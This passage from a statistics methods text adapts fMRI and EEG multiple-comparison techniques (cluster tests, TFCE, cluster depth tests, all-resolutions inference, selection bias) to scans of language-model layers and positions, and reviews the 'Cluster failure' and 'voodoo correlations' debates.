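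The formula depends on how smooth the map is. Smoothness is usually measured by the width, at half its height, of the bell-shaped filter that would make independent noise as smooth as the map. A stretch of the map of that width is one resolution element, or resel. If the filter is eight layers wide at half its height, a column of 32 layers contains four resels.

The theory also uses the Euler characteristic, which in a two-dimensional map is the number of separate regions above a threshold minus the number of holes in them. A single column of layers can't have holes, so there it is just the number of runs above the threshold. For a smooth normal curve with R resels and a threshold u, the expected number of runs is

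P(Z > u) + R × (√(4 ln 2)/2π) × e^(−u²/2),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term is the chance that the curve starts above the threshold, and the second is the expected number of times it crosses the threshold going up.

At a high threshold there is almost never more than one run, so the expected number of runs is nearly the same as the probability of finding any. With four resels, the expected number is 0.05 when u is 2.52. Bonferroni's one-sided threshold would be 2.96 for 32 tests and 2.24 for four, so Soares and colleagues are right to call the two corrections only roughly similar. The approximation fails at low thresholds. At u = 0, the formula gives 1.56 runs, but a probability can't exceed 1.

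Cluster tests also need a distribution of run lengths. At a one-sided p-value of 0.01, the researcher can expect 0.32 of the 32 layers to pass by chance, in 0.081 runs. Dividing the first number by the second gives an average run length of about four layers. The theory assumes a particular distribution of lengths around that average, which the researcher uses to calculate the p-value. This requires a high threshold, the same smoothness everywhere, and correlations between cells that fall with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve.

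### Testing the software on resting brains

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, checked these assumptions with pretend tasks and resting scans from 396 healthy people in Beijing and Cambridge. They later checked sign-flip tests the same way. Two of the pretend tasks alternated activity and rest in blocks of 10 or 30 seconds. The other two used short events, one with 2-second events and 6 seconds of rest, and the other with events of random length.

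The researchers drew random groups totalling 20 or 40 people. They tested either whether one group showed activity or whether two groups differed, using four amounts of smoothing and two cluster-defining thresholds. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination in the programs SPM, FSL and AFNI, about 1.9 million analyses in all. With 1,000 analyses, a correct method's measured false-positive rate should usually fall between 3.65% and 6.35%.

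Tests of single voxels were valid but often too strict. Cluster tests with a threshold of p = 0.01 gave false positives in up to 60% of analyses. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), reports 3 million analyses and a false positive rate of up to 70%. A threshold of p = 0.001 worked much better, though the rates were still often too high. The default was 0.01 in FSL and 0.001 in SPM, so a researcher's choice of program could greatly affect the false positive rate.

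The maxima give a poor idea of the typical error. In *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (2017), Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, read the typical ranges from the main figures of the published paper. The table combines those ranges with the other results.

| Method, with a nominal rate of 5% where it has one | Analyses with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, standard software | Often below 5% |
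| Clusters, threshold p = 0.01 | Mostly 20–40%, at most 70% |
| Clusters, threshold p = 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| At least ten adjacent voxels with p < 0.001 | 50–90% |
| Clusters, permutation test of two groups | About 5% |

The ten-voxel rule was a common informal practice, similar to the one used to find activity in the dead salmon. It had no nominal error rate because nobody had calculated how often chance produces ten such voxels. Eklund and colleagues measured its actual error rate in comparisons of two groups from Beijing. Only FLAME1, an FSL option that is unusually strict on data with no effect, fell outside the 50–90% range.

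The comparison of methods also covered data from people doing real tasks. In a study of words and objects, FSL gave one cluster a corrected p-value of 0.0182, while a permutation test on the same data gave 0.249.

### Why chance clusters were larger than expected

Eklund and colleagues found that real scans violate two assumptions of the theory. The first is that correlations between voxels fall with distance along a Gaussian curve. They fit this curve at short distances but fade much more slowly at long ones, so large clusters occur by chance more often than the theory allows. A low threshold makes this worse because it produces larger clusters, whose outer voxels are far apart. The second assumption is that the maps are equally smooth across the brain. False clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate, a region near the middle of the brain where the maps were especially smooth.

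The low threshold also causes errors because the formula is only an approximation, but AFNI's results suggest that this isn't the only cause. AFNI simulates smooth noise instead of using the formula, so it should work at any threshold if the noise is realistic, yet its error rates were also too high. Part of the excess came from a programming error that had gone unnoticed for 15 years, but fixing it only lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example at p = 0.01, and from 11.5% to 8.6% at p = 0.001. When Cox and colleagues let the simulated correlations fade more slowly, all the rates they tested fell, although those for block tasks stayed above 5%.

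A residual stream may violate the same assumptions more severely. In the earlier example, where each layer adds an independent contribution to a probe's reading, layers 11 and 12 correlate at 0.98. A Gaussian curve with a width of eight layers also gives 0.98 for adjacent layers, but it predicts a correlation of 0.25 between layers 11 and 19 and less than 0.01 between layers 11 and 27. The example's correlations are 0.85 and 0.75. Smoothness in the example also increases with depth. A researcher who estimated smoothness from adjacent layers and used the random field formula would therefore treat ordinary long runs as unusual.

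### The critics and the replies

Flandin and Friston (2016) responded to *Cluster failure* the day it appeared online, arguing in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that its results "endorse" random field theory. They wrote that the theory was known to hold only at high thresholds, so its failure at p = 0.01 was no surprise. They also objected that every subject had the same pretended task timings. If something in the scanner follows those timings in everyone, a one-group test will correctly detect it, and the result isn't really a false positive. They repeated the two-group comparison, where such effects cancel, at a threshold of p = 0.001 and found acceptable error rates. Flandin and Friston (2017) suggest as a rule of thumb that the threshold is probably too low if clusters contain more than one peak.

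Their reanalysis also used voxels 3 millimetres wide, close to the original resolution, instead of the 2 millimetres Eklund and colleagues had used. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, processed 47 resting scans at several resolutions and found that finer voxels gave systematically smaller p-values in SPM. On average, a cluster's p-value fell to less than half its original value. Interpolating an image adds no information, so this dependence on voxel size is a fault in the method, and researchers could easily use it to make a result significant.

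Eklund and colleagues answered the objection about timings in 2018. They tested two pretended tasks with longer rests between events, including a version in which each subject had a different order and timing of events. The error rates did not fall, and were if anything slightly higher with individual timings, so shared timings can't explain the failure of the standard cluster tests. The objection was partly right about one-group tests, where vein artefacts made even sign-flip tests fail. On the Beijing data, however, the one-group sign-flip test had an error rate close to 5%, while the standard methods did not, even with a threshold of p = 0.001.

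Cox and colleagues called the focus on the highest rates "unnecessarily alarmist". The 70% came from a single group of 40 people from Oulu, analysed at a threshold of p = 0.01 using one FSL method with little smoothing. Cox and colleagues noted that the permutation method had itself reached 40% in some tests. Eklund and colleagues replied that they had quoted the maximum to show how severe the problem could be, and agreed that doing so had led to "a too pessimistic view".

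In another letter, *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI using nonparametric control of the false discovery rate*, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017) reanalysed real task data to work out which published clusters readers could still trust. They checked which clusters would survive control of the false discovery rate. Nearly all clusters found with a threshold of p = 0.001 survived. With a threshold of p = 0.01, only clusters with a corrected p-value below about 0.00001 survived reliably. Eklund and colleagues cautioned that the 0.00001 cut-off probably depends on the software, the smoothing and the number of subjects.

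Both sides thus agree that p = 0.001 is much safer than p = 0.01 when software relies on these assumptions. Flandin and Friston also argue that formulas take less computing, give the same answer each time, and don't require exchangeability. The first two advantages hardly matter for a scan of a language model, since the researcher can reuse stored differences and fix the random seed. Exchangeability does matter, but the researcher can usually ensure it by choosing the right independent units.

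### From 40,000 studies to 2,500

The original paper stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". Newspapers repeated this claim, which covered roughly the entire fMRI literature. The authors asked the journal for a correction, but the journal first declined because the error was one of interpretation. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

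Nichols published the corrected wording on the NISOx blog, in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), with a rough estimate of how many papers used clusters with a threshold of p = 0.01 or looser. Of 40,000 papers, about 80% contained original data. About 59% of those corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of the corrected ones used clusters, and 24% of the cluster studies used a threshold that loose, which gives about 3,600 papers. By the same arithmetic, about 13,000 papers with original data had no correction, which is arguably the larger problem.

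In 2018, Eklund and colleagues recounted the fMRI publications and found 23,000, of which about 2,500, or at least 10%, had used the worst setting. Not all of these are wrong, because a large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 could survive a better analysis, but a cluster that barely passed deserves great scepticism. Nobody can check most of these papers because few researchers had shared their data.

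### Threshold-free cluster enhancement

Smith and Nichols proposed a way to avoid choosing a cluster-defining threshold in 2009. Threshold-free cluster enhancement (TFCE) tries every threshold and gives each cell credit for the size of the cluster around it at each one. The new value at a cell with statistic t is

TFCE = ∫₀ᵗ e(h)^E × h^H dh,

where h is the threshold and e(h) is the extent of the cluster containing the cell at that threshold. Pernet and colleagues use E = 0.5 and H = 2, so high thresholds count for much more than low ones, and doubling a cluster's extent multiplies its contribution by only 1.4. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, often of 0.1.

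In the example with five pairs, layer 10 has a t of 2.06. At every threshold up to 2.06, it belongs to a cluster of three layers, so its value is √3 × 2.06³/3, or 5.0. Layer 12 gets the same 5.0, plus √2 × (3.50³ − 2.06³)/3 for the thresholds at which only layers 11 and 12 remain, for a total of 21.1. Layer 11 also gets this 21.1, and the thresholds from 3.50 to 10.16, at which it is the only layer left, bring its total to 356.

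The researcher then applies the same formula after every sign flip and keeps the largest value in the map. The corrected p-value for layer 10 is 2/32, down from 4/32 with the maximum t. It falls because the layer's neighbours are strong. A layer with no effect of its own can benefit in the same way, which is a reason for caution. Layers 11 and 12 keep their earlier p-values of 1/32 and 2/32.

TFCE removes one arbitrary choice but introduces two others, E and H. Pernet and colleagues tested four combinations of them on recordings from 128 scalp electrodes. They randomly assigned real trials from ten people to two imaginary conditions, so any difference the test detected was a false positive. The error rate was close to 5% with E = 0.5 and H = 2, but the test was too strict with E = 1. Another group had found E = 1 best when weighing false positives against missed effects. *On the similarities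 of representations in artificial and brain neural networks*, which compares a speech recognition network with brain recordings, uses E = 1 and H = 2. It applies TFCE to a separate brain map for each layer of the network, so its clusters join points in the brain and in time, not layers.

These exponents come from brain data and may not be the best for a grid of layers and positions. If the sign flips are valid and the researcher fixes the exponents beforehand, a poor choice reduces power but doesn't raise the false-positive rate. Pernet and colleagues also found that their error rates became stable only after 600 to 800 shuffles, a useful minimum for any cluster test.

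### When a band of layers lights up

Papers on language models often describe a signal as a band of bright layers in a heat map, without testing the band. This is the ten-voxel rule in another form. Suppose a researcher accepts any band of at least five adjacent layers with p < 0.01. If all 640 cells were independent, fewer than one in ten million empty scans would contain such a band. But if each position has four independent blocks of eight identical layers, and the 20 positions are independent, 55% of empty scans will contain one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how correlated neighbouring layers are, and a reader can't judge it from the band's length alone.

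Some bands are long because of how the researcher measured them. Testing the residual stream after every attention step and every full layer doubles the number of bright cells in a band, much as finer voxels increase the number of voxels in a cluster. Patching overlapping windows of ten layers can spread one layer's effect over ten cells. Sign flips account for both problems if the researcher applies them to each pair's finished map, because the shuffled maps then have the same grid and overlapping windows.

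A threshold of p = 0.001 is safer than p = 0.01 when a method relies on faulty assumptions about smoothness. A valid permutation test keeps the error rate at 5% with either threshold, so a researcher who expects a faint signal across many layers can reasonably choose 0.01.

Uneven smoothness remains a problem. If later layers resemble one another more than early ones do, chance runs will be longest in the later layers. The shuffles still hold the error rate for the whole scan at 5%, but most false clusters will be in late layers, and a real signal in three early layers may be too short to pass. One remedy is to split the scan into early and late layers in advance, find the largest chance cluster in each part separately, and allow each part an error rate of 2.5%. A run in early layers then only has to be longer than the runs that chance produces in those layers.

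## Claiming that an effect lies at a particular layer or position

A cluster test can show that there is an effect somewhere in a run of layers, but not which layer has it or where it starts. Papers on language models often say that a concept "emerges at layer 12" because a significant run begins there, but that claim needs a different test.

### What a significant cluster establishes

In the last-token example, layers 10 to 15 formed a cluster with t statistics of 2.9, 3.4, 3.8, 3.6, 3.1 and 2.8. Suppose this cluster is significant. Its null hypothesis is that none of the six layers has an effect, so rejecting it leaves open whether one layer has an effect or all six do. The p-value comes from the sum of the six values, so reordering them would not change it.

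Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect*, argue that the power of cluster tests tempts brain researchers to make claims the test does not support about when an effect starts or stops. The help page *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, for the brain-recording analysis program FieldTrip, is stricter. Under its guidance, researchers can report a significant difference between two conditions, but not a significant cluster in a given area between two given times.

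Goeman, Górecki and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster extent inference revisited*, allow the claim that each cluster contains at least one active voxel. With sign flips, this claim requires the flips to be jointly valid for all cells without an effect, and the maximum statistic requires the same.

A large significant cluster locates an effect less precisely than a small one. A significant run from layer 3 to layer 30 shows only that there is an effect somewhere in those 28 layers. Goeman and colleagues describe a memory experiment with 80 people in which a cluster of 7,956 voxels lay mostly in the cerebellum. This cluster didn't establish activity in the cerebellum, because all its active voxels might have been in the part outside. Another cluster, of only 100 voxels, did establish activity there because it lay entirely inside the cerebellum.

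### Where the run begins

A layer with no effect can join a cluster because neighbouring layers have an effect. Frossard and Renaud (2021), in *The Cluster Depth Tests*, point out that a neighbour with no effect passes a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.05 about 5% of the time, and that this can happen at either end of the cluster. In a residual stream, the falsely included part may be several layers long, because when one layer passes by chance, the next ones often pass too.

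Missing the layer where an effect starts is often the larger error. Suppose the effect in the invented scan is zero up to layer 5 and then grows by 0.1 standard deviations per layer. The expected t statistic first crosses the p = 0.01 threshold at layer 10 with 40 prompt pairs, layer 8 with 160, and layer 7 with 640, although the effect begins at layer 6 in every case. A second property that begins at the same layer but grows half as fast would first cross the threshold at layer 14 with 40 pairs, and a paper might report that it emerges later than the first.

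Sassenhagen and Draschkow measured these errors in 10,000 simulations, each of which added a signal with a known start to half of 100 trials of real brain recordings. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, reports that the cluster began too early in more than 20% of runs and was wrong by at least 40 milliseconds in more than 10%. Rousselet repeated the simulation with synthetic noise and several other methods, using a signal that started at 160 milliseconds and peaked at 250.

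| Method | Median delay | Start estimated too early |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 ms | 32.3% |
| Change-point detection | 24 ms | 5.6% |
| Cluster mass | 34 ms | 0.3% |
| Cluster depth, from the start only | 40 ms | 3% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms | 1.5% |

Every method typically placed the start of the effect too late. The two simulations differ in how often a cluster starts too early, perhaps because Sassenhagen and Draschkow also grouped neighbouring electrodes, which gives noise more places to join a cluster.

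Change-point detection looks for the place where the average and variance of a sequence change, instead of testing each point. It did well in the simulations, but it will find a change even in a scan with no effect. Rousselet therefore suggests first establishing that there is an effect, for instance with the maximum statistic. It is unclear how well change-point detection would work on 32 layers, since the simulated recordings had 251 time points.

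### Cluster depth tests

Frossard and Renaud designed their test to protect the ends of a cluster. It compares each value in the cluster with chance values at the same depth, meaning the same number of steps from the cluster's edge. For the 32 layers at the last token, it could work like this:

1. Calculate the t statistics and form clusters with a threshold chosen in advance. Leave out any cluster that includes the first layer, because its true starting point is unknown.
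2. Subtract each layer's average difference from its 40 differences, so that no layer has an average effect. Then flip the signs of whole pairs at random and recalculate the t statistics.
3. Form clusters in the flipped map and record the absolute values at depth 1, depth 2 and so on. If there are several clusters, keep the largest value at each depth. If no cluster is long enough, record 0. Two clusters with values of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 would give 3.0, 3.1 and 2.8, followed by zeros.
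4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. Compare the real cluster's first value with the recorded first values, its second with the recorded second values, and so on, using a stepwise resampling method by Troendle to correct for the number of depths.
5. Repeat the whole procedure from the last layer backwards, and give each layer the larger of its two p-values.

The test works because, if a layer comes before the real effect, the layers between it and the start of the cluster have no effect either. Its value should therefore look like a chance value at that depth in the cluster, however strong the effect is in later layers. In a cluster mass test, those later layers would have made the whole cluster significant, including this layer.

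If layers 11 to 14 pass, the researcher can conclude that a real effect begins no later than layer 11 and ends no earlier than layer 14, though some layers in between may have no effect. In Frossard and Renaud's example, 15 people saw images for either 16 or 166 milliseconds. At one electrode, the cluster mass test found a cluster from 125 to 257 milliseconds, and the depth tests confirmed an effect from 127 to 248. Correcting for all 64 electrodes shrank that interval to 161–165 milliseconds. A researcher can correct for 20 token positions in the same way, by taking the largest value at each depth across all of them, and this will probably shrink the range of confirmed layers similarly.

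A signal in a language model often lasts until the final layer, so the backward test has no end to measure from. The forward test can still support a claim about where the effect begins, but not about how long it lasts. A more serious problem is that the method assumes noise has the same variance and correlation all along the sequence, whereas neighbouring layers tend to become more alike with depth. The guarantee is also approximate, and it holds only if each cluster contains a single block of real effects. When Frossard and Renaud put two blocks one time point apart, the error rate rose, though never above 10%.

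### How many layers in a region have an effect

All-resolutions inference gives a lower bound on how many cells in a region have a real effect. Rosenblatt, Finos and colleagues applied it to fMRI in *All-Resolutions Inference for Brain Imaging* (2018). With 95% confidence, the bounds are correct for every possible region at once, so the researcher may choose regions after seeing the map.

The method uses the Simes test, which asks whether a set of n cells contains any effect. It sorts their p-values and rejects the null hypothesis if, for any i, the i-th smallest is no more than i × 0.05/n. In the example, layers 10 to 15 have p-values of about 0.0061, 0.0016, 0.0005, 0.0009, 0.0036 and 0.0079. Suppose that the family is the 32 layers at the last token and the other layers show nothing unusual. The Simes test rejects for all 32 layers. It still rejects without layer 12, and without layers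 12 and 13, but no longer once layer 11 is gone too. The largest set that might be entirely empty therefore has 29 layers. Chen, Goeman and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Cluster Thresholding with Spatial Activation Guarantees Using All-resolutions Inference*, call this size h and give the bound for a region S as

d(S) = the largest value, over j = 1, 2, 3, …, of (number of cells in S with p ≤ 0.05j/h) − j + 1.

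With j = 1, the cut-off is 0.0017 and three layers in the cluster pass, which gives a lower bound of 3. Larger values of j give a bound of only 2, so at least three of the six layers have an effect. If the researcher had named all 640 cells as the family and the rest of the grid had shown no effect, the bound would be zero.

The bound is most useful when the signal is moderate and similar across layers. If all six layers had a t statistic of 3.2, each p-value would be 0.0027 and h would be 27. No layer would pass the cut-off for j = 1, but all six would pass the cut-off for j = 2, so the bound would be 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher could say that at least five of the six layers have an effect, but could not claim an effect at any particular layer.

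Like the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the Simes test requires independence or a kind of positive dependence, and it tends to be too cautious when cells are strongly correlated. Two newer versions, Notip and pARI, use sign flips to adjust the cut-offs to the actual dependence. Peyrouset, Neuvial and Thirion compared them on 37 fMRI contrasts in *Cluster Size Matters* (2025). In one contrast, the original method guaranteed that 46% of the largest cluster was active, and both newer versions guaranteed 82%. But pARI's recommended setting for brain images can't detect anything in a region of fewer than 27 voxels, which would make it nearly useless for a column of 32 layers. A researcher using pARI on a scan should set that minimum to zero before looking at the data.

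Goeman and colleagues get a bound from the length of the run alone, by counting the fewest cells they would have to delete to leave no run long enough to be significant. If runs of more than five layers are significant, deleting one layer breaks up a run of six, so the bound is 1. For a run of 20, the bound is only 3, or 15% of the layers. The bounds for their four largest brain clusters were much higher, at 33% to 40%, because splitting a solid block of voxels requires deleting a whole sheet of them rather than the single cell that splits a row.

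This bound is always above zero for a significant cluster, but the Simes bound can be zero. Rosenblatt and colleagues found four clusters that were significant under random field theory but in which all-resolutions inference could not guarantee even one active voxel. One of these clusters had 698 voxels and p < 0.001.

### Testing one layer against another

None of these methods shows that layer 11 differs from layer 14. Suppose the researcher chose both layers in advance, and their average differences are 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations. With 40 pairs, the t statistics are 2.28 and 1.77 and the p-values are 0.028 and 0.084, so only layer 11 is significant. Those two results don't test the difference between the layers, and Rousselet counts treating them as if they did among the errors in claims about where an effect starts.

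The result of a direct comparison within pairs depends on how strongly the two layers correlate. If they have the same standard deviation and correlate at r, its t statistic is

(t₁₁ − t₁₄)/√(2(1 − r)).

| Correlation between the layers | t for the comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.98 | 2.53 | 0.016 |

The two separate p-values are the same in every row, so you can't tell from them whether the layers differ. With a correlation of 0.98, the layers do differ significantly, but only by 0.08 standard deviations, which may not matter in practice.

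A peak found in the scan needs a wider comparison because the researcher chose it for being high. With 32 layers, the researcher can compare all 496 pairs and use sign flips to find how large the biggest t statistic gets by chance. The researcher can then rule out any layer whose effect is significantly smaller than another layer's. If layers 11 to 14 remain, the paper should name all four as candidates for the peak.

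### How often the same peak returns

Resampling shows how much the peak depends on the particular prompts. The researcher draws 40 prompt pairs with replacement from the original 40, recalculates the map, notes which layer has the highest value, and repeats this a few thousand times. If ten layers are equally good and interchangeable, each should come out highest about a tenth of the time over many new samples. If the researcher trains a probe on the resampled pairs, all copies of a pair must go into the same set, either training or test, or the probe will be tested on examples it has already seen.

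A high return rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because every resample is drawn from the original sample and carries over its chance variation. If two layers are equally good, one of them will lead by at least one standard error in about 32% of samples, and that layer will then lead in at least 84% of the resamples. The return rate is mainly useful as a warning when it is low.

The same resamples can give a confidence interval for the distance between two peaks, as *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* does for the timing of brain responses. Bajwa and Poesio's ordering of behaviours by depth would need such intervals, for example for the seven-layer gap between the deception and sycophancy peaks.

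### What location means in a network

A probe at layer 12 reads the residual stream, which contains everything that the earlier layers wrote at that position. Layer 5 may have written the information that the probe detects, and layer 12 may have added nothing. Patching the residual stream at layer 12 also replaces all the earlier layers' contributions. To attribute an effect to layer 12 itself, the researcher has to probe or patch only what that layer adds to the stream.

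The best layer for reading information may also be a poor place to change the model's behaviour. Okamoto and Sarti could read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8 of 80. They took the difference in activations between a conversation with, say, a professor and one with a student, added it at one layer, and measured what fraction of the expected change reached a probe at the last layer they sampled. That fraction was 0.01 when they added the difference at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise. They cite three earlier studies that also found a gap between where information is readable and where it has an effect.

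Their evidence that late patches change what the model writes is weaker. About a third of the five most likely next tokens changed, but the divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities was only around 10⁻⁸. With a divergence that small, no token's probability can have moved by even 0.001, so the tokens that changed places must have been nearly tied.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing results gave no insight into which layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Tracing had pointed to the multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers as the place where models store facts, which seemed a good reason to edit those layers. Tracing results were related to editing success in one variant of the task, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better. Tracing finds places where restoring the original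 activation brings the answer back, while an edit only has to write something that overrides the answer before the output.

Redundant pathways can hide a layer from patching altogether. Suppose that layers 9 and 14 can each supply the correct answer independently. Replacing layer 9's output with one from a corrupted prompt then changes nothing, because layer 14 still supplies the answer, and the reverse is also true. The result depends on how the layers combine and on the direction of the patch:

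| How the two layers combine | Corrupting one layer in a normal run | Restoring one layer in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No loss | Full recovery |
| Both are necessary | Full loss | No recovery |
| Their effects add equally | Half the loss | Half the recovery |

Using more prompts won't reveal a redundant layer, because the true effect of corrupting it alone is zero. Patching in both directions helps, as does corrupting two layers together. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and the maximum statistic can correct for testing them all, as it does for single cells. A search of pairs could still miss three or more redundant layers. Very different mechanisms can also produce the same patching map.

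### Showing the whole map

A heat map that blanks out every cell below the threshold makes a gradual rise across layers look like a sudden start. Taylor and colleagues recommend transparent thresholding, which shows cells above the threshold in full colour with an outline and fades the rest as their statistic falls. In one of their maps, opacity below the threshold falls with the square of the statistic, so a cell at half the threshold would have a quarter of the full opacity.

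When people were removed one at a time from a group of 47, one removal cut the number of significant clusters in the usual thresholded maps by 25% and another raised it by 18%, while the transparent maps hardly changed. Some of that stability is expected because consecutive maps share nearly all their data, but the comparison shows how much of the apparent change came from the threshold.

Taylor and colleagues also recommend using colour to show effect size and using the test statistic only for thresholding. In a scan, the colour could show the average difference in probe score or the average change in output after patching, with an outline around cells that pass the corrected threshold. The caption should name the correction and the family of tests.

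No statistical guarantee applies to the faint cells, and readers may see a pattern in them that isn't there. Taylor and colleagues address a similar risk by extending the map beyond the subject's body to show how strong the background noise is. When they did this with a new dead salmon, the faint colours clearly had nothing to do with the fish's anatomy. A language model has no such background, because activations before the first differing token are identical in both prompts. The researcher can instead print one sign-flipped map beside the real one, in the same colours, to show readers what bands of layers look like when they arise by chance.

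## Measuring the size of an effect at a place chosen by the scan

A paper that names a best layer usually also reports the signal's strength there, as an average difference, a correlation or a probe's accuracy. If the researcher used the same data to choose the layer and to measure the signal, the reported strength will be too high on average. This overestimate is selection bias, and correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove it.

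### Why the highest value is too high

Every measured effect is the true effect plus a chance error. A researcher who picks the highest of many measurements tends to pick one with a large positive error. If every true effect is zero and the errors are independent standard normal values, the largest of 32 measurements averages about 2.1, and the largest of 1,024 averages about 3.2.

With 40 prompt pairs, the standard error in the invented scan is 1/√40, or 0.16 standard deviations. If no cell has a real effect and the cells are independent, the best of 32 layers will show a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations on average, and the best of all 640 cells about 0.49. The table shows results for scans where some of the 32 layers have a real effect.

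| True effect, in standard deviations | Average reported at the peak | Average true effect at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None at any layer | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.3 at every layer | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 at one layer, none elsewhere | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 at one layer, none elsewhere | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the real layer has the highest value in only 84% of scans, and an empty layer has it in the rest. In the last row, the real layer's effect is so large that chance doesn't affect which layer is chosen. The bias is as large on a plateau as in an empty scan, because chance alone determines which layer has the highest value. Plateaus are common in language models, but their layers are usually correlated, which reduces the bias. If the 32 layers formed four blocks of eight identical results, the bias in the second row would be 0.16 instead of 0.33.

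Probe accuracy has the same problem. If the probes at 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 90% and were tested on 200 examples with independent errors, the best would score about 94%. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its deception probes reach "a maximum of >90% accuracy", with accuracy near 50% in early layers and highest in the middle ones. A bias of a few points couldn't produce a rise of that size, but it could easily affect which of two detectors looks better when they differ by three points.

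### The dispute over brain and personality

Brain imaging researchers argued about this bias in 2009. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) described correlations that seemed too high to be true. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a region's response to angry speech.

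Measurement error limits how high such correlations should be. The expected correlation between two measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how well repeated measurements of the same people agree. Vul and colleagues put reliability at about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, so the expected correlation is at most about 0.74, even if the underlying quantities correlate perfectly.

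Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations, asked the researchers how they had calculated them, and received replies about 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with a trait, kept the voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. To show the effect of this procedure, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. The voxels that passed p < 0.01 had a correlation of about 0.8 with an invented trait, because with 10 people a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to pass that threshold.

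The same year, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis, also known as double dipping, in 57 of the papers, and 20 more gave too little detail to tell. They didn't conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the circular result.

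In one experiment by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, and only then divided the data into training and test halves. A classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Once they made the selection independent of the test data, accuracy on the real data fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task. Splitting a probe's data into training and test halves doesn't prevent this inflation if the researcher has already used the test half to choose the layer.

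Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the criticised studies, some of which were Lieberman's own. They accepted that correlations selected in this way are biased, but argued that testing every voxel is a valid way to find where a correlation exists, and that the reported values only describe the result. They added that noise alone rarely produces large correlations at typical sample sizes, and that Vul and colleagues' own survey implied a "rather modest" bias of about 0.12. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, also called Vul and colleagues' argument overstated, and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference.

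Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, answered that researchers had treated the values as real measurements. One of the criticised papers reported that activity in a brain region explained 74% of the variance in how accurately people sense their own bodies, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. The studies in the survey that found correlations of 0.8 had 12 people on average, fewer than the typical study. Vul and colleagues also rejected the figure of 0.12, because the bias differs from study to study and only a reanalysis can measure it. They knew of one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, which lowered a correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56 and the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%.

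Lieberman and colleagues were right that a properly corrected scan can show where a correlation exists. But their defence does not support the reported size of the correlation, which is what most readers remember.

### Significant and still too large

A correction limits how often cells with no effect pass the threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimated effect sizes are unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated studies. An estimate can also be unbiased without a correction.

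Bonferroni's correction makes the overestimate worse if the researcher reports only the cells that pass. In the invented scan, only measured effects above about 0.70 standard deviations pass, so a true effect of 0.5 is reported as about 0.8 on average when it passes.

This inflation occurs even if the researcher chose the place in advance. In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) simulated tests of brain regions fixed beforehand, with 20 people, a true correlation of 0.4 and a threshold of p < 0.005. Only 13% of the tests were significant, and their average correlation was 0.69, because no correlation below 0.6 could reach significance. Yarkoni therefore attributes most of the inflation in the literature to small samples and strict thresholds rather than to circular analysis. In a real example, a study of 14 people found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a follow-up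 with 53 people found −0.28. To avoid this part of the bias, a researcher can report the estimate at every planned layer, whether or not it is significant.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that selection can also distort a comparison other than the one used for selection. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. A cluster test of A against D, with the familywise error rate held at 5%, found the region. They then compared A with B inside it, using the same data. This comparison was falsely significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the cluster test was more likely to select voxels where noise raised the activity in A. The same error can occur when a researcher picks a layer because it separates deceptive prompts from honest ones, then uses the same data to compare deceptive with playful prompts there.

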